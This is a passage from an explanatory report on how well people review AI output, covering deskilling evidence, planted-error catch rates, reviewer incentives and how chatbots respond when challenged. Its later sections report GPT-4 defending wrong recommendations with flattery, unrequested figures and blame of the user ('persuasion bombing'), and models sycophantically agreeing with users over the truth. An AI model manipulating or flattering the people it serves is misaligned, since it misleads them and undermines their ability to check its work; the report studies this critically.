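In the repeated experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, which is roughly the equivalent of self-automation for a fraction problem. They solved 65% of the last problems, while people who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group.

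Some of the gap between people who took answers and people who took hints could come from differences that existed beforehand, so the gap alone doesn't show that taking answers does harm. People who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, against 77% in the comparison group, although neither group had received any help. Those non-users were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though a pretest of three easy problems didn't reveal it. A similar difference could explain some of the gap between centaurs and self-automators.

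The randomized comparison doesn't have this weakness, but it is unclear how much of the effect is a loss of skill. The comparison group had just practiced on about a dozen problems, seeing the right solution after each mistake, and many people in the AI group had missed that practice. The AI group may also have been less motivated. Nobody's pay depended on right answers, and in two of the three experiments the AI group skipped significantly more problems. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with the AI, so the effect might be gone by the next day. As a reason to worry about longer-term effects, they cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who had practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version of the AI that guided students toward the answer reduced the harm.

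### Doctors who stopped seeing as much

Experienced professionals have more skill to lose than people paid a few dollars to solve fraction problems, and the best-known evidence about them comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

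The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland. It covers 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after, when they were using AI in other examinations.

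The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the study wasn't randomized, so the fall could have other causes. The mix of patients may have changed, especially if doctors tended to use AI on only some kinds of patient. The season may also have mattered, or the rate may have been falling already. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal, and the review's search found no other direct evidence of such a decline.

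A newer trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterward. The patients in the last period were older and more often had symptoms, and the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for such differences. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward, differences that could be due to chance.

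The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were using AI regularly when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could fade once doctors stop using AI. They also mention a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. If doctors get into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks, they might lose that habit quickly once the marks are gone.

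A less reassuring explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the AI. It didn't improve their results even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been averse to using it. Some found its sound signal disturbing. If so, their results don't show what dependence does to skill. The trial also had so few doctors that it could have missed a modest loss. The experienced group's results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between.

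### When AI helps people learn

The best evidence for a gain comes from law. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* summarizes a randomized trial that Daniel Schwarcz and three colleagues ran with about 100 law students. The students had to understand a set of legal sources, apply them to a client's problem, and revise the resulting memo. Those who used AI to understand the sources produced work that was 50% to 70% better, and finished faster. Everyone then analyzed the client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better.

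The students in the trial applied the same sources that they had just studied, so those who had used AI began the analysis with a better grasp of the relevant law, and presumably with better notes. Minnesota Law reports that the researchers themselves point to this stronger foundation. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz argues that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer", which is a broader claim than the trial supports. Testing it would require giving the students a new problem with new sources and no AI.

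Even so, the result counts against the idea that any use of AI weakens independent work. It probably differs from the results of the fractions experiments because of what the AI supplied. An answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next, whereas a clear account of the law is what a student needs to advise the client. The centaurs asked about methods and industry background, which is closer to how the law students used AI than to asking for an answer. That makes it more plausible that the centaurs learned something, although nobody tested this.

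### What skill loss would mean for reviewers

None of these experiments tested whether people who rely on AI get worse at reviewing its output. The colonoscopy studies come closest, because finding a growth on a screen and finding a mistake in a document both depend on noticing something easy to miss.

A modest loss of skill could remove most of the benefit of review. The reviewer in the first section caught 60% of the weaker system's errors and cut the total in 1,000 outputs from 100 to 85. Suppose the catch rate falls by a fifth, about the same relative decline as in Poland, to 48%. The reviewer then misses 52 errors and still spoils 45 right outputs, for a total of 97. Skill at review may not fall in proportion to skill at the work itself, but this reviewer could not get much worse before review added more errors than it removed.

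Reviewers are also in the position of the Polish doctors, not the Norwegian ones, because their job exists only while the AI is in use. They never get a period without it in which a lost habit might return. If reliance on AI also makes people give up sooner, as Liu and colleagues found, it would most harm the slow parts of reviewing, such as tracing a figure back to page 94 of a filing.

The skills new employees never develop may be a bigger problem than the skills experts lose. A consultant who has solved several brand cases without AI knows that interviews can contradict the conclusion drawn from a spreadsheet, and will check the interviews first when reviewing someone else's memo. A first-year self-automator never learns this, but the firm may ask that person to review the AI's output ten years later.

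But being good at the work doesn't guarantee being good at review. In the last part of the Minnesota trial, all of the students used AI to revise their memos. This was the comparison group's first use of AI, according to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog that discusses the trial. Weak memos often improved, but some students who had written the strongest memos on their own accepted changes that made those memos worse.

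## How many AI errors do human reviewers catch?

In most experiments that measured this, people caught between a fifth and a half of the AI's errors. Researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. They give people a mix of right and wrong AI output, then check the work people hand in.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

The largest of these experiments used puzzles rather than office work. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short problems of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

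Most participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as they worked on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on roughly half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore it or reject its answers.

In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71% when it was right, which is 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is about 14 points fewer (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, almost half of the total. When they did open it, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

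The 80% overstates how often the chatbot misled people. People without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so probably many of those who accepted the tempting answer would have reached it alone. The 14-point fall is a better estimate of the harm the chatbot did. But the 80% is more relevant to oversight, because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake as the AI is no use as a check on it.

People can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one, so the catch rate includes only the cases where they answered correctly. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong accepted its answer 73% of the time, gave a different wrong answer 7% of the time, and found the right answer 20% of the time.

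In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no limit (72% against 75%). But in the pooled analysis, the time limit reduced corrections from about 18% to 6% of wrong answers, and raised rejections without a correct replacement from about 6% to 14%. A hurried reviewer may notice that something is wrong without having time to fix it, though in an office they could still send the work back.

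The third experiment, with 450 people, had the most encouraging result. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they got right, and were told after each one whether their answer was correct. The participants given bonuses and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group given neither. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious.

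People with bonuses and feedback still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong, solving 45.5% of puzzles compared with 64% when they had no chatbot. That 19-point fall was larger than the 12-point fall in the other group. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Office reviewers rarely get feedback like this, because anyone who could tell them straight away which errors they had missed would hardly need them to do the review.

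### Doctors reviewing drafts and scans

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, either factual mistakes or omissions that could harm the patient.

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with errors in AI-drafted patient messages, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

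The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unchanged. Since 65% to 75% of the errors got through, they must have edited roughly three in ten of the wrong drafts without fixing the error. A clinic that counted every edited draft as a caught error would have estimated the catch rate at about twice its real level.

With so few physicians, these figures are rough. If 6 of 20 catch an error, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

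In an older experiment, the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but still missed over half. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the middle group 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

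One trial had more favorable results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model, and the researchers planted no errors. The paper reports that the cardiologists identified most of AMIE's hallucinations, and that the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, which a doctor can see at a glance in the records. The cardiologists also supplied the paper's estimate that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained a clinically significant hallucination, so that figure can't include any they failed to notice. The main advantage of planted errors is that the researchers know about all of them, including the ones nobody finds.

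### Does it matter that the work came from an AI?

Software developers say they check AI's work more carefully than a colleague's, as might be expected of reviewers who distrust AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Of these, 61% said they require more evidence before approving a change written by AI than one written by a person.

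Reviewers may not behave as they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, telling them either that a person had written it or that an AI had. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was harder to follow. The survey and the experiment don't flatly contradict each other, because judging a single revision is a smaller task than reviewing a whole pull request. Still, reviewers' stated standards are poor evidence of how many errors they catch.

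Whether teachers were told that a proposed grade came from a colleague or an AI made a difference in only one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers had already marked each of the exercise's five answers right or wrong. The 5 was too harsh for an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for an exercise with one, which deserved a 2. Teachers were told who or what had proposed the grade, and then gave their own.

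The teachers only had to count the right answers. Even so, when the proposed grade was too harsh, their own grades differed from the fair one by an average of 1.4 points if the proposed grade came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the gaps were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, which was not a statistically significant difference.

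Whether a grading error was lenient or harsh affected teachers' corrections more than who had supposedly made it. Regardless of the supposed source, they corrected less of a lenient error than of a harsh one, perhaps because they would rather raise a student's grade than lower it.

These gaps don't measure the share of errors that teachers caught. If the proposed grade was 3 points off, an average gap of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers fixed the grade completely and half left it alone, or that every teacher moved it halfway to the correct grade.

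Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* emphasizes that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to a harsh AI. The paper is more cautious, because the estimates for some of these groups overlap. It attributes the main result to teachers taking strictness as a sign of competence. But teachers rated even a harsh AI as less able than a colleague, although the gap was smaller than for a lenient AI, so it's hard to see why they would defer to the harsh AI more than to a colleague.

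### Physicians who trusted the AI too little

People can also give AI too little weight. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used a survey experiment with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark to compare trust in an AI with trust in a dipstick, an ordinary urine test. The physicians read about hypothetical patients and estimated each one's chance of having a urinary tract infection. They then saw a result from either the AI or the dipstick and estimated the chance again.

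Each physician in this part of the survey saw results from only one of the two methods. Huang and colleagues stated the same accuracy for both methods, with a positive result for 80% of patients with an infection and a negative result for 60% of patients without one. A positive result should therefore double the odds of infection (80% ÷ 40%), and a negative result should cut them to a third (20% ÷ 60%). A physician who initially estimated a 50% chance of infection should raise it to 67% after a positive result or lower it to 25% after a negative one.

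On average, the physicians changed their estimates by 18 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 11 after an AI result, which is 41% less. About a third of those who saw the AI's results practically ignored them, changing their estimates by less than 3 points for most patients. Only 7% did the same with the dipstick results.

The physicians gave the AI's results too little weight mainly when those results were negative. According to the paper's estimates, a physician who began at 50% would move to about 65% after a positive AI result, close to the correct 67%, but only to about 35% after a negative one, instead of the correct 25%. With the dipstick they got both about right. After a negative result, physicians were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic if the result came from the AI rather than the dipstick.

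This experiment has no catch rate because nobody planted errors in it, but it does show why distrust can't replace checking. A physician who ignores the AI avoids its mistakes but also loses its correct answers, so both the catch rate and the overcorrection rate, as defined in the first section, go up. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) also found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

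Several differences between the tasks could help explain why these physicians trusted the AI so much less than the people solving puzzles did. The physicians had to commit to an estimate before they saw the AI's result, had years of experience with the condition, and knew that the AI was often wrong. The people solving puzzles could ask the AI before they had thought about the problem at all, and they got a confident explanation with the answer. No experiment here separates the effects of these differences.

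The Danish physicians also counted the same evidence twice. In a later part of the survey, some of them learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result in its prediction. They still prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they saw a positive dipstick result next to a positive AI result as when they saw the AI result alone, although the dipstick added no new information. A reviewer who asks the same model twice and counts the answers as two opinions makes much the same mistake.

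### Why there is no single catch rate

The results depend heavily on what counts as a catch. In the puzzles, people rejected 27% of the wrong answers but corrected only 20%. In the patient messages, physicians edited more than half of the wrong drafts but fixed about 30%. The share of errors noticed or changed therefore can't be compared with the share corrected.

How many errors reviewers catch depends partly on the kind of error. A reviewer can compare a wrong number with its source, but if a reply to a patient leaves out a warning, nothing on the page looks wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers planted bugs in AI-written code that they gave to students. Most were small changes, such as a different operator or number, which are easy to overlook. The AI also introduced bugs about as often as the researchers planted them, so counting only the planted bugs would have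 left out many that the students needed to find.

Errors were also much more common in these experiments than they are when good AI systems do routine work. The chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, 4 of the 18 patient messages contained errors, and every teacher saw a wrong grade. If people watch less carefully when errors are rare, as older research on automation suggests, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors in a long run of mostly good output than they did in these experiments.

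### How closely do these experiments resemble paid review?

The puzzle experiments least resemble real review at work. Participants were asking for help with a problem, not checking somebody else's work, and most had no stake in getting the answer right. That makes them more like self-automators than reviewers. The teachers did a familiar task, but only once, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. The Danish physicians received about $78, but the patients and the AI were hypothetical.

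The patient-message simulation is closest to real practice, because physicians do review drafts like these. Despite the small sample, its catch rate of 25% to 35% is probably the best starting point for a rough estimate of expert review of AI-written text.

Reviewers at work could catch more errors than participants in these experiments. They may know the patient or the client, they can ask a colleague, and they could lose their job over a mistake. But they could also catch fewer, because they get tired and have other work to do. Participants know that somebody is watching them, and they look at every item because that is the task.

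At work, people may not review AI output at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a dataset from the code-sharing site GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. Skipped reviews lower the share of errors people catch. For example, if people review half of the outputs and catch 30% of the errors in those, they catch 15% of all errors.

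Data from real workplaces could answer much of this question, but few organizations seem to collect it. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training doctors to use AI that writes clinical notes, points out that studies of these tools in practice measure time saved and the burden on doctors, but not whether doctors catch the AI's errors.

The table gives the share of errors that people corrected, where the sources report it. For the test of *EduPanel* from the first section, it gives the share that experts detected, whether or not they changed their own rating.

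| Experiment | Task | Reviewers | Errors planted | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | Lab and online participants | Tempting wrong answers on about half of the puzzles | 20% overall; 6% with a 30-second limit; 37% with bonuses and feedback |
| Biro and colleagues | Replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | Errors in 4 of 18 drafts | 25–35% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammogram ratings | 27 radiologists | 12 wrong suggestions out of 50 | 20% (least experienced) to 46% (most experienced) |
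| *EduPanel* | Ratings of teaching videos | Education experts | Errors in the AI's output | 44% detected |
| Goulas and colleagues | Grading an exercise | 1,339 teachers | One grade, 3 points too low or too high | No share given; with the AI label, the average error shrank by 47% (harsh) or 40% (lenient) |
| Singh and colleagues | Accepting code revisions | 385 developers | Wrong revisions | No share given in the summary by Rahman and colleagues |

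## Why do reviewers let errors through?

Reviewers often miss errors they could have found, as many of the Greek teachers did. Carelessness is only part of the reason. Rejecting an answer usually makes more work than accepting it, and people who don't know the subject can't see some errors. A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake also has little reason to keep looking. Generative AI adds a problem older machines didn't have, because a reviewer who doubts an answer can ask the system about it and get a persuasive reply.

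### The extra work of saying no

Beck and colleagues tested whether people accept more wrong answers when rejecting one takes extra effort. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in similar work.

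Everyone saw the same ten tables, but the researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure as wrong, while the others only had to flag it. The AI's first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The results cover only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

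Participants who had to type in a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. The researchers stress this result in the paper's abstract, but these participants also flagged fewer correct figures by mistake. Overall they were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics and time taken.

Accuracy rose by 2 points even though people missed more errors, so the share of correct figures they wrongly flagged must have fallen by at least about 5 points. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to flag anything, rather than worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. That could be an improvement if the AI is usually right, but not if missing an error is much worse than rechecking a correct figure.

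Typing one number also takes very little effort. Someone who rejects a draft legal memo may have to rewrite it and then explain to a manager why it's late, so the temptation to accept is probably stronger in an office than it was here.

The bonus in Beck and colleagues' study had no consistent effect, which isn't surprising given its size. It was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant, on top of £1.95 for doing the task. Shaw and Nave's combination of bonuses and feedback did help people reject wrong answers. Beck and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a small prize for a few winners doesn't help, but not that incentives in general are ineffective.

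### Errors that people don't recognize

How often participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on anything the researchers varied. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a real figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Only 21% of participants correctly judged a BlackBerry figure that was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

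Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 on tables with a right one. If they had often sensed a problem and decided not to pursue it, we might expect them to have hesitated over the wrong figures. It seems more likely that many of the errors looked fine to them. A very diligent participant could have applied the rules, which were at the bottom of every screen, but only after realizing that one was relevant.

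Even diligent reviewers can miss errors if they lack the knowledge to spot them. An analyst offered a bonus to compare every figure with the filing might do so and still not know that the figure in the filing covers only the company's European factories.

### Do skeptics make better reviewers?

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI and automation. The paper's other main finding is that, among them, skeptics of AI were more accurate than people who liked it. The skeptics missed fewer errors, although they also flagged more correct figures by mistake. The participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the people who liked AI.

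The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the skeptics may have been accurate because they read more carefully or were more comfortable with tables, rather than because they were skeptical. The paper calls attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but it compares them with demographic factors such as age and sex. The kind of error surely mattered more than attitudes did.

The experiment also favored skeptics, because the AI was wrong on four of the seven tables. Suppose a skeptic catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 35% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly flags 25%. If 400 of 700 figures are wrong, the skeptic makes 185 mistakes and the enthusiast 235. If only 35 are wrong, the skeptic makes about 240 and the enthusiast about 180. A firm that chose reviewers for their distrust of AI could therefore end up with more mistakes than if it had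 chosen enthusiasts, once the AI improved, much as the Danish physicians lost correct results through distrust.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

One reason is that reviewers find errors less often as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 60% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer finds an error about every 80 minutes. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they find one about every 14 hours. Someone who works for nearly two working days without finding an error will be tempted to skim, especially with other work waiting.

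A suspicious detail is also weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones contain something that looks odd. When half of all outputs are wrong, an odd-looking one has an 88% chance of being wrong. When only 2% are wrong, the chance is about 13%, so the reviewer investigates seven false alarms for every real error. After a few weeks of this, even an attentive reviewer may start to let odd-looking details go because most of them are fine, but some of the outputs they let through will be wrong.

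A better AI probably makes different errors too. If developers eliminate typos and misread columns first, most of the remaining errors will be the kind that Beck and colleagues' participants caught 31% of the time. A reviewer's catch rate could then fall by half even if they checked as carefully as before.

In that experiment, participants whose AI started with three right figures did no worse on the later tables than those whose AI started with three wrong ones. But participants in both groups spent less than four minutes on the first three tables, so the experiment is a poor test of whether months of good work from the same system would make reviewers less careful.

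### Recruiters with a better AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) is the best-known attempt to test whether a better AI makes people less careful, and it appeared before most offices had ChatGPT. It begins with a mathematical model in which checking takes effort but always reveals the right answer.

Suppose a right decision is worth $10 to the reviewer and a check costs them $1. They will check only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI has a 15% chance of error, they check every decision, so every final decision is right. With a better AI that has an 8% chance of error, they stop checking and 8% of the final decisions are wrong. The reviewer behaves sensibly in both cases, but their employer may lose far more than $10 from a bad decision and would have preferred the check.

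To test this idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required math. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters got feedback on 12 practice applications, then decided on 32 that counted toward a bonus of up to $20.

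| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Time per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 sec | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 sec | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 sec | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 sec | 85% |

(Figures for the groups with AI are estimates that adjust for the recruiters' characteristics.)

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application than everyone else. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent no longer than those with no AI, although it was wrong often enough to deserve some attention.

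The difference in accuracy is much less convincing. The one-point gap between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also scored each decision from 1 to 10, based on whether it was right and how confident the recruiter was. The group with the weaker AI scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the two AIs in different words, so the wording may have mattered as much as the 75% and 85% figures.

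The stronger version has spread anyway. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the "Bad" AI outperformed those with the "Good" one.

We can also use the table to estimate what share of the AI's mistakes recruiters caught. Each decision was a yes or a no, so overruling a wrong recommendation always gave the right answer. The figures imply that recruiters overruled about half of the 85% AI's mistakes and a fifth of its right recommendations, compared with about 95% and 31% for the 75% AI. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it's hard to believe that people who were right 72% of the time on their own caught nearly every mistake. Small changes in the inputs change these estimates a lot, and the weaker AI may not have been right on exactly 75% of the 32 applications that counted.

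Even if better AI makes reviewers less careful, that alone is not a reason for firms to buy worse AI, because fewer errors can still get through. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and as a result its reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the number of errors that get past the reviewer drops from 40 to 14. However, the reviewer now catches 6 errors instead of 60, and may be paid the same salary.

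### When the AI argues back

Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who could distrust a dial but not question it, consultants in the BCG study could question GPT-4. Some checked its facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed with its recommendation. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Randazzo and five colleagues, examines GPT-4's replies.

According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, GPT-4 usually defended its original answer, and did so more forcefully the more a consultant pushed. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". They sort the replies into three kinds of appeal, using Aristotle's terms:

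- **Credibility (*ethos*).** GPT-4 apologized for a mistake but treated it as minor, or set out its calculations at length. In one reply it blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.
- **Logic (*logos*).** It added comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes users receiving large amounts of data and analysis that they hadn't requested.
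- **Emotion (*pathos*).** It praised the consultant's judgment, echoed their wording, and wrote "we" as if the two were partners.

Walsh describes how the AI typically responded to challenges without changing its conclusion. It answered the first challenge with more statistics, and further questions with apologies, flattery and promises of transparency. After that, its replies mixed all three kinds of appeal.

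The flattery can make a consultant feel that they have won the argument. A reply that begins by agreeing with an objection and ends with the same recommendation looks like the result of a review, so the consultant can move on even though nobody has reread the interviews.

### How many consultants argued with GPT-4?

Accounts of the study give different numbers. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while the abstract of Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244 consultants. A newsletter from Skills4Good AI, which sells training in how to check AI output, also reports 132 attempts at validation.

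The figures are consistent if 244 consultants had GPT-4 for the brand case and wrote 4,339 prompts in total, and 72 of them challenged its answers 132 times in all. That averages 18 prompts per consultant, close to the 20 or so that Candelon and colleagues reported. Walsh's wording suggests that the 72 wrote all of the prompts, but that would be 60 each. Consultants with GPT-4 spent about half an hour on the case, so the 72 would have had to write two prompts a minute while also reading the replies.

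If this is right, 172 of the 244 consultants, or 70%, never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, though some may have checked its work elsewhere, as the centaurs tended to. Persuasion bombing is a response to objections, so it can't have swayed consultants who made none. It can therefore explain only a minority of the wrong memos, unless most of them came from the 72 consultants who did challenge GPT-4.

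The 72 who did challenge GPT-4 made fewer than two challenges each on average. If each made at least one, no more than 30 can have made three or more. The account of how GPT-4's replies escalated under repeated pressure may therefore be based on a few dozen conversations.

### How strong is the evidence?

The study carefully describes what one model, GPT-4, wrote in response to one problem, which was designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4 defended its wrong answers harder than it would have defended right ones. If a consultant had challenged a correct recommendation, extra data and a firm reply would have been useful.

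Researchers also can't tell from the logs how much the replies changed people's decisions. A consultant who gave in after three rounds might have accepted GPT-4's answer after a one-line reply. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some consultants to question GPT-4 and others to spend the same amount of time with the original documents.

Downes (2026) objects that the model is dated, that the case may not have had a correct answer, and that the AI did what people do when someone tells them to validate their answer. The second objection seems weak, because the large majority of consultants without AI reached the answer the researchers considered right. The third is better, because asking for the reasoning behind a recommendation is asking for a defense of it, so a defense is a reasonable response.

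This kind of persuasion is a problem for reviewers who check an answer by asking the system that wrote it. It can't explain the errors missed by the physicians who reviewed draft messages or the teachers who reviewed grades, because they weren't questioning a chatbot. When Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", she went well beyond the evidence.

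### Models that give in

Other research has found almost the opposite fault, called sycophancy, in which models often agree with users when they shouldn't. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, describe work by Anthropic which found that leading AI assistants can favor replies that match a user's views over more truthful ones. Training encourages this because developers train models partly on which replies people prefer, and people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy.

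Ferrazzi and Smith also describe a study in *Science* in which Stanford researchers compared advice on personal conflicts from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models endorsed what users had done much more often than people did, and users often preferred the more agreeable models. The study shows that the problem isn't confined to one company, but judging how someone treated a friend differs from deciding which brand to invest in.

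The 2026 experiment in which a model rejected many of its own correct answers is closer to office review. It shows that a recent model can abandon a correct answer simply because it has to review that answer. Nobody was pressing the model to change its answers, so this isn't sycophancy in the usual sense.

The evidence suggests that newer models are more likely to give in when challenged than to defend their answers, although none of these studies repeated the consultants' challenges with a 2025 or 2026 model. Today's models may not behave as GPT-4 did in 2023, and they may not respond to challenges in one consistent way.

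The two behaviors may have the same cause. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answer and the user's latest message. If the user asks for a justification, the model will probably give one. If the user says the answer is really Brand B, the model becomes more likely to agree. The wording of a challenge may therefore affect the reply as much as the facts do. This explanation is plausible but not established, since some consultants told GPT-4 outright that they disagreed and it still did not change its answer.

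### Why the chat is a poor place to check an answer

A challenge is useful only if the model responds differently when it's wrong. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the reviewer asks, "Are you sure?" The table compares three imaginary models. The stubborn model keeps 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The agreeable model keeps 40% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The ideal model keeps 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

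| | Stubborn model | Agreeable model | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the answer was right if the model stands by it | 81% | 84% | 95% |
| Chance the answer was right if the model backs down | 67% | 77% | 20% |

The stubborn model nearly always keeps its answer when challenged, so the reviewer learns almost nothing when it does. This mainly lowers the catch rate. When the agreeable model changes its answer, the original still has a 77% chance of being right, so a reviewer who treats the change as proof of an error will usually throw out good work, which mainly raises the overcorrection rate. Reviewers can't easily tell which kind of model they have, and the same model may behave differently from one question to the next.

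Even so, a chat can help a reviewer find evidence. If the reply cites the page of a filing that a figure came from, the reviewer can check the figure there rather than rely on how confident or apologetic the model sounds. In the brand case, the consultants could have done the same with the interview notes.

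## Does adding a person improve on the AI alone?

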